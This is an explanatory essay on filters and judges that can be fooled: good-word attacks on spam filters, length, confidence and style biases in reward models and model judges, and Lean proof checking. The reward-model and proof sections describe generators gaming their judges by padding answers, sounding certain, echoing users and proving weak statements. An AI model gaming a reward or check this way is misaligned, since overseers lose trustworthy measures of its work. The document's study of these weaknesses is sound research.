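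## Spam filters and senders who adapt

A language model trained against a word counter gains nothing by scrambling its sentences, so it tends to keep whatever grammar it had. Spammers, by contrast, benefit from what the filter misses, because they write the message to deliver the advertisement or fraudulent link that the filter should stop. They will change anything else about the message to get it through.

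### How innocent words cancel guilty ones

The classic statistical spam filters compare a sum of word weights with a threshold, as the simplest moderation filters do. A naive Bayes filter gets its weights from word frequencies. In simplified form, the weight of a word w is

log(P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate))

Here P(w | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. The total, plus a constant for how common spam is, estimates the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence, although words tend to occur together. A maximum-entropy filter, also called logistic regression, adds up weights in the same way but fits them jointly to a set of labelled messages.

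Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and the filter blocks a message if the odds of spam exceed four to one. The threshold for the base-2 log odds is therefore 2.

| Word | Where it is more common | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| mortgage | 8 times as common in spam | +3 |
| winner | 4 times as common in spam | +2 |
| meeting | 4 times as common in legitimate mail | −2 |
| agenda | 8 times as common in legitimate mail | −3 |

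A message with "mortgage" and "winner" scores 5, so the filter blocks it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 3, which is still too high. Adding "agenda" as well lowers it to 0, and the message gets through with its offer unchanged.

The designer can't just remove the negative weights, because they protect real mail. Without them, the filter would block a colleague's note about the agenda for a mortgage meeting. But with them, a sender who knows enough words with negative weights can get any spam message through by adding those words.

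### How many words it takes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a sender would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. They set both filters to block 10 per cent of legitimate mail, a figure partly inflated by labelling mistakes.

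| Source of the added words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | Backfires | Backfires |
| Common English words (best list) | 898 | 845 |
| Words much commoner in ordinary English than in spam (best list) | 112 | 149 |
| Words found with feedback from the filter, quick search | 59 | 20 |
| Words found with feedback from the filter, thorough search | 29 | 9 |

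Random words made messages look more like spam to both filters. Spammers had already been padding their messages with random words, so the average dictionary word had become slightly suspicious.

Senders without feedback also had to guess which list to use. Words from news articles worked best against naive Bayes, where senders needed 112 of them, but senders needed 735 against maximum entropy. Words from Usenet, an early system of discussion groups, worked best against maximum entropy but worst against naive Bayes.

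In the last two rows, the sender can submit test messages and learn which ones the filter blocks. The quick search took 3,000 to 4,300 test messages on average, and the thorough search took more than 60,000. Lowd and Meek point out that even 100,000 tests would be reasonable for someone sending ten million messages, but 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only a thousand accounts.

### Why the more accurate filter was easier to fool

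On ordinary mail, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31 per cent less spam than naive Bayes. But a sender with feedback could defeat it with 9 words, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. Even the quick search against maximum entropy produced a more effective word list than the thorough search against naive Bayes.

The reason is that maximum entropy gave some words much larger weights than naive Bayes did. Lowd and Meek rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked message was 1 point above the threshold. The word most indicative of legitimate mail then had a weight of −0.63 in the maximum-entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes, so adding one word could move that message nearly two thirds of the way to the maximum-entropy filter's threshold. Without feedback, senders had no reliable way to find such words, and the more accurate filter held up slightly better against the best word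 list.

Lowd and Meek also trained a maximum-entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attacks then needed 60 to 100 per cent more words, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes. A stronger penalty still might have helped, though it would have made the filter somewhat less accurate on ordinary mail. A designer who compared the two filters only on ordinary mail would have chosen the maximum-entropy filter, even though it was easier to defeat.

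### What the sender can find out

Before these experiments, people disagreed about whether added words worked. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that companies' claims tended to match what they sold. Two companies that sold other kinds of filter said added words could defeat Bayesian filters, while a company that sold a Bayesian filter said they had little effect.

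In his earlier test, random words got only 0.04 per cent of modified messages through. He then sent 10,000 messages to a single user, with a way to learn which ones arrived, and found a small set of words that got messages past the filter. He concluded that such attacks were real but either were impractical or could be defeated, and that filters should give senders no feedback.

Another defence is to give each user a different filter. Paul Graham, a programmer who helped to popularise Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that the words that best mark a person's mail as legitimate are the names of friends and family and the terms that person uses at work. These differ from person to person, so a spammer can't easily guess them. Lowd and Meek didn't test this argument, because they trained one filter on everyone's mail, so a list of words that beat it would have worked on every account it protected.

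### Retraining

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. When spammers overuse an innocent word, a filter retrained on recent mail treats that word as weaker evidence that a message is legitimate.

To test this, they added words to each spam message one at a time until it passed the filter or they had added 100 words. They put the altered spam into the training data, weighted it more heavily than the older messages, and retrained both filters. The table shows how much less spam each filter blocked under attack than it did originally.

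| Filter and attack | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, quick search | 62.5% less | About the same |
| Naive Bayes, thorough search | 87.2% less | 1.4% more |
| Maximum entropy, quick search | 99.8% less | 0.3% more |
| Maximum entropy, thorough search | 99.9% less | 0.2% less |

Suppose that 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages arrive, and that each filter normally blocks 900 of the spam and 100 of the legitimate ones. The leak rate, the share of delivered mail that is spam, is then 10 per cent. The quick attack would raise it to 42 per cent for naive Bayes and 53 per cent for maximum entropy. The second figure is worse than the 50 per cent that would result from having no filter. Retraining would return both to about 10 per cent.

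But the test used the same word lists that produced the new training data, so it doesn't show how the retrained filters would perform against new lists. A retrained filter still adds up weights, and it must still treat some words as innocent to protect legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek say the outcome depends on who adapts faster, and they hope it will be the filter.

Retraining also lets senders influence the filter. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, found that someone who controlled 1 per cent of the training messages could make a popular filter block so much legitimate mail that it became useless. Testing each new message's effect on the filter before adding it to the training data greatly reduced the damage.

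### Blocking a message for its worst part

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, changed the structure of the filter instead. Their filter splits each message into segments and treats the whole message as spam if any segment is spam. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that each segment is spam, the probability for the message is

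1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Suppose a message has "mortgage" and "winner" in its first half and "meeting" and "agenda" in its second. With the weights above, the first half totals 5, which means odds of 32 to 1, or a spam probability of 0.97. The second half has a probability of 0.03. The message as a whole comes to 0.97, which is above the threshold of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1), so the filter blocks it. Adding innocent words to the second half can't bring the result below 0.97.

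Now suppose a work email mentions a mortgage agenda in its first half and a meeting with a prize winner in its second. The word weights in each half add up to 0, which gives each half a probability of 0.5. The whole email comes to 0.75 and gets through. Both messages contain the same four words, so any filter that adds up word weights must block both or pass both.

Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of splitting messages. The best one ignored word positions, so it couldn't have separated those two emails. It sorted words into guilty, neutral and innocent groups by how often they appeared in spam and legitimate training messages, and treated each group as a segment. Any innocent words a sender adds go into the innocent group, so they can't dilute the guilty one. In a simple sum, enough innocent words can offset any number of guilty ones, but this filter blocks a message once the guilty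 group's probability is above the threshold, whatever else the message contains.

The researchers used 36,674 messages from a public collection, training the filters on one batch and testing them on the next in date order. They added innocent words to half of the spam and set each filter so that 90 per cent of the messages it blocked were spam. The table shows the share of all spam that each filter caught.

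| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Split by word group | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Split into halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Half of the spam had no added words, so a filter that missed every altered message could still score about 50 per cent. Assuming each filter still caught unaltered spam at its old rate, the word-group filter caught about 89 per cent of the altered messages, while logistic regression caught 15 per cent and naive Bayes 2 per cent. When the researchers ran their method without splitting the messages, it behaved almost exactly like logistic regression, so the improvement came from the splitting.

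This protection made the word-group filter worse on unaltered mail, where it missed 3.7 per cent of spam, compared with 1.4 per cent for logistic regression. Jorgensen and colleagues also tried discarding everything except the group identified as spam. Added words then had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 75.7 per cent of spam, which suggests that a filter also needs information from the other words.

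Senders could also adapt to the filter that split messages into halves. It caught 67.3 per cent of spam when the added words came at the end, but only 50.6 per cent when they were spread through the message. In the most extreme test, the researchers added to all of the spam every word that the filters associated with legitimate mail. The word-group filter still caught 74.3 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent for logistic regression, but nearly a quarter of what it blocked was legitimate. The researchers considered every filter defeated for practical purposes, though no real sender would know the filters so completely.

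The filter's main advantage over retraining is that it doesn't need to have seen altered spam before. In a separate experiment, retraining helped all the ordinary filters, but Jorgensen and colleagues warn that this works only if senders keep using the same words.

One filter in the study, which judged messages by how well they compressed, did better when it read less of each message. By default it read the first 2,500 bytes, so it missed many of the words added at the end. With 500 added words, it caught 70.2 per cent of spam when it read 5,000 bytes and 62.7 per cent when it read 10,000. A sender could presumably get round this by putting the innocent words first.

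### Moving the message into a picture

All of these filters work only if the offer appears in the text. *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (Fumera, Pillai and Roli, 2006) describes how spammers had begun to put the offer in attached pictures instead, which made analysis of the body text ineffective.

A text-only filter has an expressivity gap because it can't tell an advertisement sent as an image from a holiday photograph if the accompanying words are the same. If the filter could detect that a message contained a picture, retraining could teach it to distrust short messages with pictures, but it would then block many of the photographs too.

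Fumera and colleagues proposed reading the text in the picture and analysing it with the rest of the message. This gives the judge a new feature, as the thick white lines did for people watching the robot. Senders responded by changing the pictures. According to *A survey and experimental evaluation of image spam filtering techniques* (Roli, 2011), they often varied each copy at random so it wouldn't match known spam, and distorted the text so character-recognition software couldn't read it.

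QR codes later reopened the same gap by letting senders put a link in a picture. Microsoft noticed a rise in such attacks in September 2023. Filters designed to check ordinary links struggled with them, partly because email services didn't commonly analyse every image in every message. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Microsoft counted 7.6 million QR-code threats in January 2026 and 18.7 million in March. Microsoft detected 8.3 billion phishing emails over the quarter, so even the March figure was less than 1 per cent of the monthly average.

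### Filters in 2026

The best commercial filters now stop nearly all spam in independent tests. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, sent 97,781 spam emails and 1,177 legitimate ones through eleven filters in May 2026. Eight caught more than 99.8 per cent of the spam and blocked no legitimate mail. Rspamd, a free open-source filter, caught 68 per cent and blocked 3.3 per cent of the legitimate mail.

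These results probably make the industry look somewhat better than it is, because half of the products tested took part privately and their results remain unpublished. The test also included only 1,177 legitimate messages. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate message in 400 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of blocking none of them.

Besides words, modern filters use many other features, including the sender's reputation and technical checks on where a message came from. Senders can exploit these too. One of the hardest messages in the test was a fake warning that the recipient's web domain had been suspended. The attacker sent it through Jira, a system for tracking work requests, so it came from a trusted service and passed a standard authentication check. If a filter relies heavily on reputation, a trusted sender can offset signs of spam, as a very innocent word can in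 a filter that scores words.

Another message looked like a routine purchase order from a real business account. Its text was short and plain, and the harmful link was inside an attached Word document. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes a more elaborate campaign that delivered malicious software using emails attached to other emails, calendar invitations and a redirect through Microsoft's own sign-in system. As with image spam, a filter reading only the body text couldn't find the harmful content.

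Google says in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. Up to about 10,000 a minute could still get through. In December 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* credited a new language model, trained on spam, phishing and malware, with blocking 20 per cent more spam. The two figures must measure different things, since a filter that already stops 99.9 per cent of spam can't stop 20 per cent more of the same mail. The new model also reviews 1,000 times as many user reports a day, which could help Gmail adapt faster.

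### Spam written by language models

Research by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda found that AI was producing more than half of spam, Columbia Engineering reported in 2025. The researchers studied malicious emails that Barracuda had detected, so their estimate doesn't cover spam that escaped detection. They found that senders mainly used AI to correct and polish their writing, without changing their basic strategies.

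Polished writing removes some of the clues that filters use. In *SoK*, a review of machine-written phishing, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested ten publicly available detectors, including the widely used open-source filters Rspamd and SpamAssassin. Nine did worse on machine-written mail than on human-written mail. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the detector that did best on human-written mail scored 0.78 on that mail and 0.53 on machine-written mail. The human-written and machine-written messages came from different collections, so some of the difference may not be due to who wrote them. The test also didn't include the commercial filters that did best in May 2026.

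Chen and colleagues also measured how strongly messages used persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority. In human-written mail, phishing scored higher than legitimate messages on every combination of techniques they reported. In machine-written mail, most of these differences disappeared or reversed. Language models made phishing more persuasive, but they often made legitimate mail more persuasive by a larger amount. A clue can therefore lose its value because honest senders change how they write, even if spammers do nothing to hide it.

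Language models also make it easy to produce many versions of a message. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that attackers appear to be testing different wordings to see which get past defences and attract more clicks. This resembles the feedback-guided searches in Lowd and Meek's experiments, except that senders can now vary the whole message instead of adding words.

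Other messages are unique to their recipient. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, researchers searched the web for information about 7,700 participants and had language models write an email for each. People clicked on these almost three times as often as on generic phishing, whether a person or a model had written the generic version. Personalised messages may also be harder for a filter to learn from, because they may not come in thousands of near-identical copies.

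## Length and style in reward models and model judges

Like essay scorers, early reward models relied heavily on length, even though they processed the whole answer in order and so could in principle have detected anything a human reader would. Reward models learn their features from examples of the answers people prefer, whereas spam filters and essay scorers mostly rely on features that a designer chose.

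### Fitting scores to comparisons

The formula that turns two reward-model scores into the chance that one answer beats the other dates from 1952, when Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a statistical model of paired comparisons. In a shorter notation than the one in the first section, the Bradley–Terry model is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. An answer that leads by 1 point has a 73 per cent chance, and one that leads by 3 points has a 95 per cent chance.

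Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model, as Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe. The language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, and a single linear layer turns that list into a score. Training then adjusts both parts to reduce the average, over all labelled pairs, of

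−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

This penalty is 0.69 when the two answers score the same, 0.05 when the preferred answer leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3, so it is largest for confident mistakes.

### From a slight preference to a strong one

Suppose people choose the longer of two answers 55.7 per cent of the time, and the reward model learns only this. The best fit scores the longer answer higher by log(0.557/0.443), or about 0.23, which accurately reflects how often people prefer it.

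Suppose a generator writes long and short answers equally often, and developers train it on this reward with a KL penalty of weight β. By the tilt formula, the odds of a long answer become e^(0.23/β). With β = 1, the generator writes long answers 55.7 per cent of the time, as often as people preferred them. With β = 0.1 the share is 91 per cent, and with β = 0.04 it is 99.7 per cent, even though the people who compared the answers were almost evenly split.

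The reward model may also extend the preference for longer answers to length differences that never appeared in its training data. If a 50-word difference adds 0.23 to the reward and every extra word counts the same, a 500-word difference adds 2.3, and the model predicts that the longer answer will win 91 per cent of the time. A generator that can write at any length will soon produce answers that differ by this much.

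### How much length explained in 2023

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack ranks answers from technical forums by their upvotes. RLCD contains conversations, each with two replies by a language model that was told to write one better and one worse. They trained a reward model on each set, then used it to train a generator based on Llama-7B.

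| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Answer length before training, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Answer length after training, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

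The correlations compare eight answers to the same prompt. They can be high even when the preference in the data is slight, because a correlation measures how closely the score follows length, not how much each extra word adds to the score. If a score were simply proportional to length, its correlation with length would be 1 even if longer answers had won only 51 per cent of the comparisons. The correlation of 0.72 means that length accounted for about half the variation in the WebGPT model's scores, and the model had learned too little about other qualities to outweigh length.

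To calculate the last row, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into 20-token length bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands. This comparison is weak because training made nearly all the answers longer, so few bands contained many answers from both before and after training. When they tripled the KL penalty, answers stayed much shorter, and 15 per cent of the gain was not due to length. On Stack, answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so the generator had less room to raise its score by writing longer ones.

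The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that used only length:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The reward is highest when an answer is exactly L tokens long. L was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models simulating human annotators then compared the answers with the original generator's on 500 prompts per dataset. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

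| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Choosing the longest of 8 original answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The annotators were language models and may also have favored long answers. That could explain the result on Stack, where choosing the longest of eight answers did almost as well as training. It fits less well on WebGPT and RLCD, where the longest of eight answers were longer than those from the generator trained on length but won far less often.

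If training solved its objective exactly, a length reward would leave the mix of answers at each length unchanged, as choosing the longest answer does. Real training evidently changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the generator learned to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, its win rate fell to 53 per cent on WebGPT and 51 per cent on RLCD. Even so, the reward model achieved little in win rate that a one-line length formula couldn't.

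### Newer reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested one reward model from 2023 and four newer ones, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. They collected a correct answer and a wrong answer to each of a set of school maths problems. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. They then had a language model pad the correct answers to an average of 477 words. The first two columns of figures show how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. The last column shows the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2.

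| Reward model | Ordinary correct answer | Padded correct answer | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

The 2023 model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer once padding had made it longer. The newer models instead chose the wrong answer more often once the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. The shorter answer was wrong in these comparisons, so choosing it differs from reasonably preferring a short correct answer to a padded one. Some of the drop in accuracy might still be justified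 if the padding introduced mistakes.

In the last column, the newer models' scores still rise with length, but those correlations combine answers to many prompts, and good answers may tend to be longer. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation was only 0.10 on general prompts and 0.08 on maths problems. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues had found values between 0.55 and 0.72, although they used different prompts and generators.

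The newer models penalised uncertainty more consistently. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of the correct answer reduced how often the five models chose it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On multiple-choice maths questions, the top model on RewardBench 2 scored a hesitant correct answer higher than a confident wrong one only 26.5 per cent of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hesitant one higher 0.7 per cent of the time. A generator trained on these scores would tend to get more reward for sounding certain, especially when its answer was wrong.

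When a maths question listed four possible answers in a sentence, the same model's accuracy also differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. Fein and colleagues took questions that each model could answer correctly and added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models then preferred the user's answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time.

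*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists several formatting features that reward models can exploit, including paragraph breaks and exclamation marks.

Reward models differ in their biases. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared an earlier Skywork model with ArmoRM, which combines scores for 19 objectives. It reported the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. For length, d was −1.13 for Skywork and −0.02 for ArmoRM, which suggests that only Skywork penalised longer answers. For heavier formatting, d was −0.95 for Skywork and +0.91 for ArmoRM.

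These figures are very uncertain because Nadaf tested length on only three pairs of answers and formatting on two. If the length figure came from paired differences, a model with no length bias would produce an effect at least this large about 19 per cent of the time. Nadaf acknowledges the instability and recommends 10 to 30 times as many examples.

Another of Nadaf's experiments seems to conflict with this finding, but it provides little evidence about verbosity itself. Pushing the Skywork model's internal activity in a direction associated with verbosity raised the score it gave, but so did directions associated with confidence and with hedging, which should be close to opposites. The directions probably have something else in common that the model rewards.

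Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that the leading reward model on RewardBench 2 can score meaningless text higher than good reference answers. The model's high rank shows only that it does well on the kinds of answer in the benchmark.

### Is this an expressivity gap?

An expressivity gap probably doesn't explain length bias. A reward model with billions of parameters receives every word of the answer, and the language model inside it can represent far more than length. Padding made some of the newer models less accurate, but Fein and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy without retraining the models, so those models already had the information they needed.

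The training data may be at fault instead, as it was for the bracket classifiers that learned only to count. The newer reward models support this explanation. They have the same general structure as the 2023 model, but their developers chose the data differently and the bias reversed. Size alone can't account for the change, because the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model also penalises padding.

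Singhal and colleagues studied how the length bias develops by tracking the difference between the reward model's two scores for each pair during training. For most pairs the difference stayed near zero, which means the model had learned little from them. In most of the pairs it ranked confidently and correctly, people had preferred the longer answer. When it was confident but wrong, it had usually chosen the longer answer. A few easy examples had apparently taught the model to use length, and it never learned enough from the harder ones to correct this.

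Balancing the data so that long and short answers win equally often may not be enough to remove a reward model's correlation with length. On RLCD, balancing reduced the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62. On Stack, it removed the correlation, and the reward model still chose the preferred answer 61.9 per cent of the time, so it could learn other features.

The labels may also favour length. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who find a complex answer hard to evaluate may take its length as a sign of thoroughness. A better reward model would then learn the raters' mistake more accurately. In that case there may be an expressivity gap after all, between the raters and the answers they compared. If raters can't check a medical claim, for example, they may have to give a careful answer and a padded one the same credit for accuracy, and can then choose between them by length.

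Length is also not always a fault, since a longer answer may contain more useful information, as Singhal and colleagues point out. Yang and colleagues offer a clearer test, which is to check whether the score changes when an answer's length changes but its quality doesn't. The padded maths answers come close to meeting that condition, but the test is much harder to apply to advice or fiction, where adding words nearly always changes the content.

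### One score for many qualities

Wang and colleagues explain length bias by treating a reward model as a lossy compression of what people want. In their view, the compression keeps the features that are easiest to represent, and length is easier to represent than accuracy or concision. The generator then exploits this by adding words, which is easier than reasoning better.

They argue that the problem extends beyond ordinary reward models. Models that score each step of a solution also give longer steps higher scores, even when the logic is the same. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model, can produce the same shortcut when optimisation goes far enough.

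A judge that gives each answer a single score can still take many qualities into account. If people's preferences put all the answers in one order, a single score for each answer can reproduce that order exactly, however many qualities the order depends on. But the score doesn't show why an answer did well. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each correct fact and one point for every 100 words. A generator can then make up for a missing fact by adding 100 words, because the reward model responds to accuracy but gives length too much weight.

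The newer reward models are also a problem for the simplest version of the compression argument, because they give padded answers lower scores even though length is as easy to represent as ever. A defender could reply that "shorter is better" is as crude and as easy to learn as "longer is better", and that the developers reversed the shortcut without making the models much better at weighing length against correctness. The models' results on the padded maths answers fit this reply, but their good results on the ordinary answers show that they had learned a lot besides length.

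### Preferences that go in a circle

A Bradley–Terry score cannot represent one kind of preference, however large the model. Suppose a rater chooses the more accurate of two answers when the difference in accuracy is obvious, and the longer one otherwise. To this rater, a two-point difference is obvious but a one-point difference is not.

| Answer | Accuracy out of 10 | Words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 100 |
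| B | 8 | 200 |
| C | 7 | 300 |

The rater prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the preferred answer is longer and only slightly less accurate. But the rater prefers A to C, because C is clearly less accurate. To agree with all three choices, a reward model would have to score B above A, C above B, and A above C, which is impossible. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each comparison, although this rater would make the same choices every time. More data or parameters wouldn't help.

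Preferences can be inconsistent with the model even when they don't form a cycle. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 70 per cent of the time, the model multiplies the odds, which implies that A beats C 84 per cent of the time. If A actually beats C only 70 per cent of the time, no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

A reward model that scores each answer separately can't represent a rater who prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A judge that compares two answers directly can represent these preferences, because it doesn't have to score each answer on its own. But even a judge that represented the rater perfectly would give a generator no best answer to aim for, since each of the three loses to another.

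The gap can't explain most of the biases above, though. Choosing between a padded correct answer and a wrong one involves no circular preferences, and a single score could easily rank the correct answer first. How much circular preferences matter in practice depends on how common they are among real raters.

### Controlling for style on leaderboards

Language models that compare answers can have the same biases as reward models, and so can people. This affects public leaderboards, which often rank chatbots by how frequently their answers win. One remedy is to add style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, the log odds that chatbot X beats chatbot Y become

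r(X) − r(Y) + γ · (length of X's answer − length of Y's answer)

The fit estimates γ, the effect of extra length, from all the comparisons, and the leaderboard then ranks the chatbots by r alone. Suppose X wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with Y, or log odds of 0.41. If X's answers are always longer and the extra length adds 0.30 to the log odds, subtracting it leaves 0.11, an estimated win rate of about 53 per cent for answers of equal length.

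Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between answers from two unnamed models, introduced an adjustment for length and formatting in August 2024. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. AlpacaEval, which uses a language model as the judge, also reports a length-controlled win rate, and Fein and colleagues used it in some of their tests.

Such an adjustment can remove too much. If X writes longer answers because it explains more, some of the 0.30 may be credit for the explanations. The formula captures only that longer answers tend to win, so it can't separate votes for length from votes for what the extra words contained. The adjusted ranking is therefore an imperfect measure of substance, but it is still useful, because a chatbot that falls a long way has probably been winning partly on style.

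### Judges that favour familiar writing

A model judge may also favour writing like its own. Fein and colleagues looked for a related bias in reward models using 4,800 answers and ten language models. They compared the probability each language model assigned to an answer with the median for the other nine. This shows whether the answer is in that model's style or is simply probable under all of them. The scores of all five reward models correlated with these measures. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some language models they were between 0.2 and 0.4, which accounts for 4 to 16 per cent of the variation in how the answers ranked.

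The effect is modest, and it sometimes penalized a style. Malik and colleagues had separately found that reward models rank answers from their own family of language models slightly higher on average. Developers who train a generator with a reward model from the same family may therefore see slightly inflated scores.

A bias towards familiar writing matters most when that writing isn't good enough. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standard it expects of people. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models completed about two thirds of what the grading required. In a later round, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested, including the two that led Epoch's index of AI capabilities,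 met the standard.

A judge that favoured its own style could overlook flaws in work written in that style. For example, an agent that reviewed its own draft might approve work that its employer would send back. If developers used such a judge to score a generator, the generator could earn higher scores by writing more like the judge.

Having the judge reason before it gives a score may not solve this. Wang and colleagues report that, on a fixed set of test examples, language-model judges that reasoned first did better than ones that answered immediately. When the researchers used the judges to train a generator, this advantage shrank and often reversed.

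## Proof checkers and test suites

A judge can be very simple if the generator has to supply evidence along with its answer. A judge with finite memory can't check deeply nested brackets, because it has to remember how many are open. Suppose the generator must also write down the number of open brackets after each symbol, so that `(())` comes with the labels 1, 2, 1, 0. The judge then compares at most two neighbouring labels at a time, checking that the label rises by one at each opening bracket, falls by one at each closing bracket, never goes below zero, and ends at zero.

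A string has labels that pass if and only if it is correctly nested. The true labels for `())(` are 1, 0, −1, 0, and the −1 fails. If the generator writes 0 instead, the labels still fail because they don't decrease at the second closing bracket. The leak rate is therefore zero for every generator, including one trained to fool the judge.

### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematical proof is evidence of this kind if someone writes out every step. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its kernel is a fairly small program that checks them by applying fixed rules to one step at a time. Suppose a proof has established that every multiple of 4 is even and that n is a multiple of 4, and then concludes that n is even. The kernel checks that the second fact matches the condition in the first, and that the conclusion matches what the first fact then implies about n. If the proof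 had shown only that n is a multiple of 3, the kernel would reject the step.

The kernel checks the steps of a proof the same way whether the generator found them by insight, by luck or by an enormous search.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released the first complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group describes the symmetries of an object, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem lists them all. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof in roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Reading them nonstop at one line a second would take 499 days.

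The formalization exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 needed more attention. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe a flaw in a published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which they proved in a different way. Lean's kernel can't fill small gaps as a human reader can, often without noticing, so it also rejects sound proofs that skip obvious steps. This is partly why the Lean version is so long.

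### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who used them to state that a company's income minus its costs is never negative could prove it for every company, including those that lose money.

The classification of finite simple groups places every such group in one of several named kinds. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states this in a few lines of Lean, but each name depends on further definitions, including those of the 26 sporadic groups, which fit none of the infinite families.

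If a mistake in these definitions removed one sporadic group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could pass. But if a loose definition counted every group as sporadic, the theorem would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a very short proof. The checker therefore catches mistakes that make a statement false but misses those that make it too weak. If a generator wrote its own statements and was rewarded for every proof that passed, training would favour weak statements.

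Axioms need checking too, because a proof can use them without justifying them. Van Doorn added one that proves any statement, so that he could state theorems and leave out their proofs. A proof that relied on such an axiom would pass the kernel without establishing anything.

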